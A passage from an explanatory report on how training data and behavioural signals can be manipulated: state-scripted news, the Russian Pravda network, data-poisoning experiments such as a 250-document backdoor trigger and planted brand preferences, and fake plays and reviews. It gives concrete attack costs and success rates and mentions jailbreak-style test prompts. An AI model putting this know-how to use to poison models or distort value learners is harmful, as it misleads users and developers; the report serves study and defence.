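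The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favorable to those in power. Where the press was freest, the difference was small or slightly reversed, perhaps because competing newspapers find that bad news sells. The trend didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just that some languages produce more favorable answers about everything. Countries with little press freedom may still differ in other ways that affect the answers, such as how much text exists in their languages.

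The tests on commercial models took place between late 2023 and early 2025, and the companies have since retired most of those models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) reports that a rerun of the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries found the same relationship. It also reports that the findings held when the researchers repeated other tests on newer ChatGPT and Claude models and added DeepSeek and Grok. A developer could remove the gap between languages, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but the state text would remain in the training data.

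Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Their argument is persuasive that controlled media affect models, but much less persuasive as support for any estimate of how large the effect is.

They also believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. If they are right, China's scripted news is not strategic manipulation in the sense used here, because its targets were human readers. But it shows other interested parties that the method works. The team expects it to work best for an institution that publishes a great deal, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Few organisations could meet these conditions in English, but a ministry in a small country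 could meet them fairly easily in the national language, and perhaps a dominant church or employer could too.

### Censorship as suppression

Governments that script the news usually also delete what they dislike. Scripting and deletion can have similar effects on a learner, but they leave different traces. Suppose 100 people in a province each write a post about its governor, 60 to complain and 40 to praise him. If censors delete 45 of the complaints, praise makes up 40 of the remaining 55 posts, or 73%. To reach the same share by fabrication, the governor's office would have to add 120 invented posts praising him.

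The posts that remain after the deletions are all genuine, so checking for fakes would find none. Even more evidence is lost if people who expect censorship never write their complaints down. A learner that treats silence as contentment will then overestimate support for the governor.

Waight and colleagues describe censorship and flooding as the state's "twin powers" over training data, but their studies don't separate the two. The first study could count only text that survived censorship, and the pattern across 37 countries could come from extra praise, missing criticism or both. Censors also can't reach most criticism written in English abroad, which may partly explain why the same model is more critical of China in English.

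Independent newspapers add to the imbalance by keeping their work out of training data. Many sit behind paywalls, and some are suing AI companies for using their articles. Authoritarian state media don't depend on subscriptions and often make everything free to read. This tilts the training data towards governments that fund their own coverage, even if nobody planned it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and publishes in dozens of languages, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard cites the French agency Viginum, which traced the sites' administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

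The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Very few people read them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The project concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

The evidence that the Pravda network intends to influence AI models is circumstantial. The network publishes a huge amount for a tiny audience and tries to rank highly in search results, both of which are consistent with that aim. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan was promoting his own methods, and his remarks don't establish what the people who run Pravda intend. Alyukov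 and colleagues also point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### A third of answers or a twentieth?

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to generate misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Ukraine's president never banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but when NewsGuard asked why he had, six of the ten chatbots offered an explanation.

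Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate. In April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. In a separate count, 34 answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support the claim. About a third of the rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports" rather than debunking the claim.

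Part of the difference lies in the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim while urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise this kind of scoring and NewsGuard's failure to publish all its prompts. The 416 answers in their own test come from 32 repetitions of just 13 prompts, so another choice of prompts might have changed the result considerably. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users come across Russian disinformation, since both groups chose questions likely to bring it up.

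The more important disagreement is about why models link to Pravda sites. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids. They reason that if Pravda had successfully groomed the models, its sites would turn up in answers to all sorts of questions. But all 34 links came in response to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered, and prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced none.

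This is good evidence that scarcity matters, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone can deliberately plant material in a data void. A propagandist could look for subjects that nobody has covered, or invent a story so obscure that only his own sites report it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign might target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Copying everything could be easier than searching for gaps, though, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them without having to know where they are.

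If data voids are the main problem, better reporting on neglected subjects would help, whatever Pravda's intentions. But chatbots would need to be able to read that reporting, and paywalls can block them.

Neither test can show that Pravda has affected the training layer. The chatbots could search the web, so an answer that cites a Pravda article shows that the article reached the retrieval layer. An answer that repeats a claim without a link might come from training, from a page the chatbot read but didn't cite, or from the chatbot's tendency to agree with a leading question. Only 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 that repeated a claim had no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots, out of ten, that never cite sources. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have tested the training layer better.

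FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) also concerns retrieval. FDD, a Washington think tank that campaigns for a tougher line on US adversaries, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the conflicts in Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and told them to cite their sources. It found state-aligned media in 57% of the answers, but that number depends heavily on counting Al Jazeera as state-aligned, which was among the most cited sources. More relevant here, Pravda or the Russian state agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine. This suggests that Pravda can turn up in response to fairly ordinary questions. One of the neutral questions asked for the latest casualty figures, on which reliable information is scarce.

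FDD also found that the chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited. Counting citations therefore overstates how much a source shaped an answer, although a reader who follows the link still reaches the propaganda.

### What reached the archive

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. It found only 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of them had been in a single monthly crawl, they would have made up about one page in 50,000, a far smaller share than the 1.64% of Chinese text that matches state media. But they could still make up much of what the archive contains on an obscure claim, and DFRLab notes that controlled experiments have compromised models with as few as 250 documents.

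DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had got into Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. DFRLab used a version without post-training, which might hide what the model had memorised. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

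The same test could not be run on Pravda, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab still expects the articles to skew future models. It has shown that they are available to developers who train on Common Crawl, but not that any model has learned from them or answers differently as a result.

Other operations had less success. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign, got nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites into Common Crawl, but DFRLab could not make Llama reproduce any of that site's content. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters may have worked. But Llama could also have trained on those pages without being able to reproduce them, because models memorise very little of their training data.

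Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media through sites posing as independent news outlets. Its articles did not get into the training data because its pages load them with scripts, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the articles. It did capture the firms' press releases, which were in plain code. Llama could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promoting a documentary on the Iraq War, as well as the phone numbers of companies that had advertised through the network. Any operator who learns of the problem can fix it by changing how the site loads its articles.

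Pravda's claims can also reach training data indirectly, through sites that cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. A developer who blocks Pravda's domains will probably still train on Wikipedia. If an editor has added a Pravda claim to an article, the model gets it from a source that most developers trust.

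### From political slant to inferred values

A model can praise a government without having inferred anything about what that government's citizens want. The prompts in the Chinese studies were about leaders, institutions and political systems, and most of NewsGuard's claims were about events. A direct test would be to ask a model what people in a country think of their government, before and after training it on scripted news, and compare its estimates with an anonymous survey. The Llama experiment could be adapted to do this.

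There is still good reason to expect the slant to carry over. A system that has to estimate what Vietnamese speakers value will draw partly on Vietnamese text, and the 37-country comparison suggests that text in such languages favours those in power. The noisy-choice formula would make matters worse, because it treats an article praising the government as something its author chose to write over the alternatives. If an editor was ordered to print the article and would have risked his job by refusing, printing it is weak evidence of what he thinks of the government. A learner that has no information about the order will count the article as a sincere opinion, and will repeat the mistake for every newspaper that received the same script.

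Some of the Russian material comes closer to planted evidence about values. One false claim NewsGuard tested was that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. The claim rested on a video that a Russian influence operation had staged, and four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The video also faked a display of what the fighters felt, so a learner that accepted it would draw the wrong conclusion about their attitudes. NewsGuard didn't ask the chatbots what those attitudes were.

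A model's answers about values may be easier to shift than its answers about events, because often no official record or fact-check contradicts a false account of what people care about. Answers about values may be harder to shift where many people have written about their lives for other reasons, in diaries, advice columns and arguments with strangers. If so, the most exposed groups are those who write little online, or whose government decides what they can publish.

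## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Developers train larger models on more text. If an interested party's influence depends on its share of that text, a campaign of a fixed size will matter less with each new model. If influence depends on the number of planted documents, adding other text will not weaken the campaign. Influence may also depend on how much genuine text covers the same subject, as it does in a data void, where little such text exists. Planted text would then have to outweigh only the genuine text on that subject.

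### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure these attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for instance, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. That share is a lot of text for a large model. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), and 0.1% of that would fill about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

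Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much planted text an attacker needs. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text.

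The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the model's output with and without the phrase, using a standard score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 points meant noticeably worse text. Planting 100 documents did not work, but 250 raised the score by more than 200 points in models of every size.

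The 250 planted documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which makes up for the smaller share. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training text when the team trained a model to switch from English to German, and when it used post-training to make a model obey harmful requests that included a trigger.

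None of this shows that 250 documents could change a model's values. The trigger phrase rarely appears outside the planted documents, so almost no other training text counteracts their effect. A user who never types the phrase won't notice a difference. Someone who wants a model to conclude that townspeople like traffic has to change its answers to ordinarily worded questions on a subject many people have already written about.

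It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives realistic post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German.

### Why competing text matters

A theory about workers and online platforms helps explain the result. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) considers a group who want a platform's algorithm to treat them better. Members add a signal to their data, such as unusual formatting in a résumé, and attach the label they want the algorithm to learn, such as "highly qualified". The platform then trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on everybody's data. The group's success is the probability that the classifier gives the chosen label to a random person's résumé with the signal added.

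*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the main result in this form:

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ

Here α is the group's share of all contributors, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. The result is a lower bound, so the group may do better than the formula gives. It assumes an ideal classifier, which always picks the most likely label given its training data.

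Suppose a platform has 100,000 résumés and 100 of their owners join the group. Then α is 0.001 and (1 − α) ÷ α is 999. If one ordinary résumé in 100,000 already has the unusual formatting, ξ is 0.00001 and the group is guaranteed to succeed at least 99% of the time. The guarantee falls to about 50% if one in 2,000 has it, and to almost zero if one in 1,000 does.

The quantity that the formula subtracts from 1 equals the number of ordinary résumés that carry the signal divided by the number that the group has altered, because the size of the whole dataset cancels out. This ratio is 1/100 in the first case and 50/100 in the second.

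If nobody else uses the signal, a fixed number of planted items is enough however large the dataset, which fits what Souly and colleagues found. If the signal is a common word or an everyday question, genuine examples multiply as the dataset grows and the planted ones have to increase with them, so influence depends on share rather than number. For a signal that occurs in a fifth of ordinary data, the formula guarantees 90% success only to a group that makes up two thirds of all contributors.

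The same number of planted posts guarantees more success when genuine posts are scarce, because the formula depends on the ratio between the two. Suppose the delivery company plants 250 posts that call for more traffic in a small town. If the residents have written only 25 posts on the subject, the formula guarantees the company at least 90% success. If they have written 250 or more, it guarantees nothing, although the company might still succeed.

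Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a site for freelancers, using a language model that tagged each one with skills. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success when the group could change both text and labels, and a few hundred when it could change only the text. The group needed even fewer when the researchers scrambled some of the other people's labels, which weakened the competing patterns. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) proves a related result, that planting a signal is harder when ordinary data strongly favours a different label. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups planting signals at once, where groups with the same target label strengthen each other and groups with rival labels work against each other.

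The theory is a simplification for language models, which do more than count labels. The formula implies that a single planted item would work when a signal has no competition, yet 100 documents failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so a model evidently needs some repetition before it learns anything. General damage to a model also follows a different pattern. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupted, and finds that the damage depends on the corrupted share, roughly as a power law.

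### Planted facts and preferences between brands

Experiments with false facts and product preferences are closer to this report's subject, because users ask about both in ordinary use, with no trigger needed. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. The model's harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. Its scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

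Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied planting text in the comment sections of other people's websites, a route open to almost anyone. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, rather than posting on live sites, and ran the pages through the filters used by one open model's developers. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates suggests that 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so it would take about 190,000 attempts to put 250 planted comments into the training data. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

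The team then trained models on text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. It tested them on new questions by checking which company's name had the higher probability in a favourable answer. Without planted text, this was the favoured company a little over half the time. The table gives some of the changes from that baseline, in percentage points. The instruction tuning, which is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, contained no planted text.

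| Parameters | Share planted | Tokens planted (approx.) | Change before instruction tuning | Change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Graf and colleagues set the share of planted text, so the amount is that share multiplied by the size of each training run. The first two models were trained on similar amounts of planted text, although the share differed tenfold, and they shifted by similar amounts before instruction tuning. For brand preferences too, quantity seems to predict the effect better than share does. Returns also diminished with quantity. In the largest model, a hundred times as much planted text less than doubled the effect.

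Instruction tuning removed most of the change in the larger models. At the highest share of planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues' largest model was very small by commercial standards, so these results are weak evidence that a campaign for a brand would fade from a commercial model. Hidden triggers may behave differently. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which triggers were more likely to persist in larger models, though those triggers were not planted during pretraining. They also cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that a gibberish trigger planted in pretraining survived two common forms of post-training.

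### Text that changes how a model behaves

Tice and colleagues, whose stories about well-behaved AI systems led models to make better choices, used far more text than any of these attacks. They trained each model on about 5.5 billion tokens of stories, roughly 13,000 times as much text as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. They found that the rate of misaligned choices also fell in scenarios that none of the stories covered, from 40% to 6%. Stories of badly behaved AI made no difference in those scenarios.

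Much of the effect survived post-training. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model given the same post-training but no stories.

Less text worked nearly as well when it came at the end of pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens of good stories in the last 1% brought the rate after post-training to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the stories ran throughout. Mainly developers can take advantage of this, because an outsider who publishes on the web cannot choose when a developer uses the text. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough for models of any size.

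Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closer to testing planted values. They trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 AI-written documents, such as institutional reports, that presented animal welfare as something that competent organisations consider and that leads to better results. The documents never told the reader to care about animals.

On a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77%, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The comparison favors the documents, because they contained about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million. The AI model that wrote the documents also graded the test.

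Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples, a small number by industry standards, even though they list its survival through conventional fine-tuning among their contributions. Other results on this kind of training are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mentions one study in which documents based on a written constitution for AI had effects that lasted through reinforcement learning, and another in which the outcome depended on the details of the training.

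It is also unclear how convincing planted text has to look. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective at increasing compassion. But *Believe It or Not* (2025), which used synthetic documents to implant false facts, found that the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. It mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and repeated the claim directly. If the same is true of values, an interested party could publish large numbers of plain, consistent pages instead of forging reports.

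Opinions that a model learns during post-training can be harder to remove. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of two groups' survey answers, then tried to undo the result. A second round of training on example answers, split about equally between Democrats and Republicans, brought even the most partisan models back to the middle. When they used pairs of better and worse answers instead, an equal split moved the models little, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to return to the middle. For some sequences of training methods, no mixture restored the balance.

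The opinions also spread to other models. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one. Liu and colleagues found that this training passed on the larger model's political leaning even when the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions. Someone who influenced one widely used model might therefore influence others whose developers never used the planted text.

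### Facts, behaviour and beliefs about what people value

If the delivery company's posts enter a model's training data, they could teach it a false fact, such as that an earlier traffic ban closed half the shops in town. They could also change its behaviour, so that it starts recommending wider roads, or distort its picture of human values, so that it overestimates how many residents want more traffic.

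As with praise for a government, a model's recommendations need not reflect what it thinks people want. It could wrongly believe that residents want wider roads but still refuse to recommend them because its developer trained it to favour cycling. The mistaken belief matters most for a learner whose job is to act on residents' wishes, because it will act on wishes they don't have.

The experiments so far measure models' own claims, choices or preferences. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked models for their own answers. They also had survey answers from Democrats and Republicans, which they could have used to check whether training distorted a model's idea of what members of each party think.

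Models learn a good deal about morality from pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for the five kinds of moral concern proposed by one psychological theory. The models already distinguished all five before post-training, which then altered some of the distinctions. Planted text could therefore plausibly affect what a model learns about human values, but a model can tell text about loyalty from text about fairness without knowing how many people put loyalty first.

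Some of Graf and colleagues' planted text made claims about what people want, such as that pilots prefer flying Boeing planes to Airbus ones and that rural drivers consistently prefer Citroën. The team's averages combine these claims with others about matters like price and safety, so they don't show whether the models came to misjudge what pilots or drivers want, or only to favour a brand. As with scripted news, asking the models to predict people's survey answers would distinguish the two. Repeating the test with increasing amounts of genuine text by pilots in the training data would show how much of it a fixed number of planted claims can outweigh.

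## Faked behaviour, ratings and reviews

People who write little online still play songs, click on links, buy things and rate them. Companies have learned from this behaviour for years, and it is attractive for value learning because many people assume that actions are harder to fake than words. But most systems that use it are built only to predict what people will play or buy next, which is narrower than what they value. Researchers have measured the distortion caused by faking mainly in music, videos and product reviews.

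### From plays and clicks to preferences

A recommender picks songs, videos or products for each user. A simple one first turns each user's behaviour into scores. A song might get 5 if a listener plays it to the end and then likes it, and 1 if she skips it within seconds. The recommender then predicts how she would score a song she hasn't heard by finding the people whose past scores are most like hers and averaging the scores they gave that song.

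Suppose Ana rates two folk songs 5 and 4, and a metal song 1. Ben rates the same songs 4, 5 and 1, and Cleo rates them 5, 5 and 2. Ben and Cleo both rated a new single 2, so the recommender predicts that Ana would too and doesn't play it for her.

Turning behaviour into scores already involves guesswork. A song may play to the end because nobody is in the room, and a listener may skip a favourite because the phone rings. People also can't play what a music service never offers them, so its earlier choices affect the evidence it uses for later ones.

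Someone who wants to promote the single can exploit the averaging by adding fake profiles. Suppose the singer's manager opens three accounts that score the older songs 5, 4 and 1, exactly as Ana does, and give the single 5. The average of all five similar listeners is now 3.8. If the recommender uses only the three closest listeners, its prediction is 5, because the fake listeners match Ana better than any real person does and replace Ben and Cleo. The manager doesn't need to know anything about Ana, because scores typical of folk fans are enough, and anyone can find out which folk songs are popular.

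New and obscure songs are the easiest to promote with fake ratings because they have few real ones. If 1,000 folk fans had already given the single a 2, three fake 5s would raise its average to only 2.01. Hardt and colleagues' theory likewise implies that signals planted in training data work better when less genuine evidence competes with them. A large number of real users gives less protection if the recommender uses only the few closest listeners, since well-made fakes can still take real users' places in that group.

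### Streaming fraud and the Michael Smith case

People can also make money directly from fake listeners. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay back almost $8.1 million. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

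Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, roughly in proportion to each song's share of all plays. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how Smith increased his share. He bought email addresses in bulk, used them to open as many as 10,000 accounts under invented names, and ran software that played his songs on those accounts continuously. In October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation of the returns. He had 1,040 accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, the total of 661,440 daily plays would bring in about $1.2 million a year.

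A sudden surge in plays of one song might have given him away, so he needed far more music than he could write. From 2018, an AI music company supplied him with hundreds of thousands of songs, which he released under random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Knuckles". In April 2023, prosecutors say, his songs got 81 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue.

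Other companies did notice. In October 2018 a distributor told him it planned to remove his releases because several services had reported abuse, and in March 2019 a streaming service accused him of fraud. He denied the accusations, and the scheme continued until 2024.

Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to each artist was negligible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. They may well have been right, but this is also why such schemes pay. As in Pareto's example of a thousand people who each lose a franc, no single musician had much reason to investigate, while Smith stood to make millions.

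The case is an imperfect guide to manipulating a learner, because Smith wanted royalties and did not need anyone to discover his songs. He could spread his plays across many songs, whereas someone promoting one song or idea would have to concentrate them, which is easier to notice. But spreading the plays hides the fraud only from a system that examines each song separately. A learner that added up plays by genre would have counted all 81 million plays toward the genres of Smith's songs.

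### Listeners who train their own feeds

Most people who distort their behaviour only want better recommendations. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023) and found that nearly 60% deliberately acted to influence what the app showed them. One respondent pressed "like" on animal and comedy videos to get away from darker material. Another watched every video in a category they liked to the end, even the dull ones. The researchers recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers may well think about algorithms more than most people do.

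Their model shows why people would do this even if the service is designed only to please them. The service first commits to a rule for turning listening into recommendations. It then plays a random mixture of music to a new user, about whom it has no information, and she chooses what to listen to. After this trial, it uses the rule to pick one kind of music to recommend from then on.

One of their examples has a majority and a minority group of listeners, and three kinds of music. In round numbers, the majority likes all pop, 90% of mainstream songs and no folk. The minority likes no pop, 90% of mainstream songs and 90% of folk. Listening to a song is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to a user who dislikes it, and skipping is worth 0. Payoffs after the trial count twice as much as payoffs during it. The service recommends folk to anyone who played some folk or played nothing, and pop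 to everyone else.

The trial is so short that a folk fan who listens honestly has a 19% chance of playing something mainstream and no folk, and the service will then send her pop. Her expected total is 0.6 from the trial plus about 1.45 afterwards, or 2.05. If she skips every mainstream song, the trial is worth only 0.3 to her, but the service can't classify her as a pop fan, and her total rises to 2.1. She therefore skips mainstream songs she enjoys, and a service that assumes her behaviour is honest concludes that folk fans dislike mainstream music.

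Haupt and colleagues also expect her to play folk songs that she dislikes. Under the rule in their example, this would gain her nothing, because avoiding everything else already guarantees her folk recommendations. It would help under a stricter rule that recommended folk only to people who had played some.

For two groups, they prove that each member would do at least as well if the others in her group listened honestly. Each person's distortion gives the service an exaggerated picture of the whole group, which then affects the recommendations its members get. Possible remedies include promising that mainstream listening won't affect recommendations, so that a folk fan can enjoy it safely, and choosing trial songs that reveal more about a listener's tastes. A learner that inferred the values of religious or ethnic minorities from such behaviour might similarly underestimate how much they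 have in common with everyone else.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* describes an experiment on how far people adapt. The researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each used it for two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing about how it worked. The player actually picked every song at random, so no difference between the groups could have come from the algorithm treating them differently.

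People who had heard about likes used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard about listening time. Those who expected recommendations used the buttons 3.6 more times than those who did not, and they also skipped more songs within the first five seconds. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But this doesn't easily explain why people who had heard about listening time used the buttons less than people who had heard nothing, since neither group's instructions mentioned likes.

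What people had heard about the algorithm had no significant effect on their average listening time, but those who expected recommendations spent less time on each song than those who did not. Nearly half the participants described adapting their behaviour to influence recommendations on real platforms. That figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and its counts varied widely.

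One participant clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. A learner can use that like to choose better songs for this person, but will misjudge the Blink-182 song if it also treats the like as evidence of what people think of it.

### Who buys fake reviews

Sellers have a simpler motive, because better reviews bring in more customers. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews, although some people belonged to several groups.

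A typical seller posts a picture of the product and a few search terms. The reviewer finds it on Amazon, buys it, ideally waits ten days, and posts a long five-star review, preferably with photographs. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer has bought the product, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase.

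A fake review costs the seller less than the refund he gives, because he also receives the money from the sale. Suppose a humidifier sells for $33, the average price of the products in the study, and costs $10 to make. If Amazon keeps $5 and the payment fee and sales tax come to $3, the seller's net cost after refunding the $33 is $18, or about $24 if he also pays the usual commission.

Most buyers of fake reviews were not new sellers trying to get started. Of roughly 1,500 products, sellers sought fake reviews for only 94 in their first month on Amazon, and the products already averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them advertised. Hardly any of the products came from well-known brands.

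Earlier studies had to infer which reviews were fake. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), as described by He and colleagues, compared hotels' reviews on Expedia, where reviewers had to have booked a room through the site, with their reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could write one. The differences suggested that manipulation was more common among independent hotels with a single owner, which have more to gain from it than chains do. Luca and Zervas (2016) treated a review as fake if Yelp's software had filtered it out. Such reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or faced many close competitors. But the filter may miss the most convincing fakes, in which case restaurants that wrote them would have looked honest.

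In the weeks after a seller started recruiting paid reviewers, the number of new reviews roughly doubled and the average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, but that count includes the paid reviewers' own purchases. To test whether the reviews increased sales, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had recruited just before this period paid for reviews but did not benefit from them, and their products did worse in Amazon's sales ranking than those of sellers who had recruited at other times.

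After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, and these contained more complaints about quality than other reviews did. This is fairly strong evidence that the fake reviews had misled customers, although star ratings are an imperfect measure of harm. It also weakens the defence of fake reviews as a kind of advertising, which would do little harm if mainly good products used it.

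Amazon eventually deleted about half of all the reviews for these products, and He and colleagues think the deletions were well targeted. But deletion took more than 100 days on average. This delay can affect AI systems as well as shoppers, because a developer who copied the reviews during that time would still have the fakes after Amazon deleted them.

### Changing what buyers seem to care about

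Most researchers who study fake reviews examine whether they make a product look better than it is. For value learning, the greater danger is that fake reviews misrepresent what customers want.

Imagine a learner that studies reviews of humidifiers to find out what buyers care about. It measures the importance of quietness by comparing the average rating in reviews that call the machine quiet with the average in those that call it noisy. There are 50 genuine reviews of each kind, averaging 4.0 and 3.5 stars, so quietness appears to be worth half a star. The same method shows that being easy to clean is worth a full star.

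A company makes a humidifier that is quiet but hard to clean, and wants the learner to rank quietness first. It plants 25 five-star reviews that praise how quiet it is and don't mention cleaning. The average for quiet machines rises to 325 ÷ 75, or 4.33, and quietness now appears to be worth 0.83 stars. With 51 planted reviews, quietness appears to be worth more than ease of cleaning.

The company would need far fewer fake reviews if it gave one star to noisy rivals. Thirteen would lower the average for noisy machines to 2.98, which is enough to put quietness first. Each has a large effect because one star is 2.5 below the noisy machines' average of 3.5, while five stars is only 1 above an average of 4.0. The company would have to buy its rivals' products to get verified status, and wouldn't get that money back from Amazon. But 13 purchases at $33 each would cost $429, compared with $918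 for 51 fake reviews of its own machine at $18 each.

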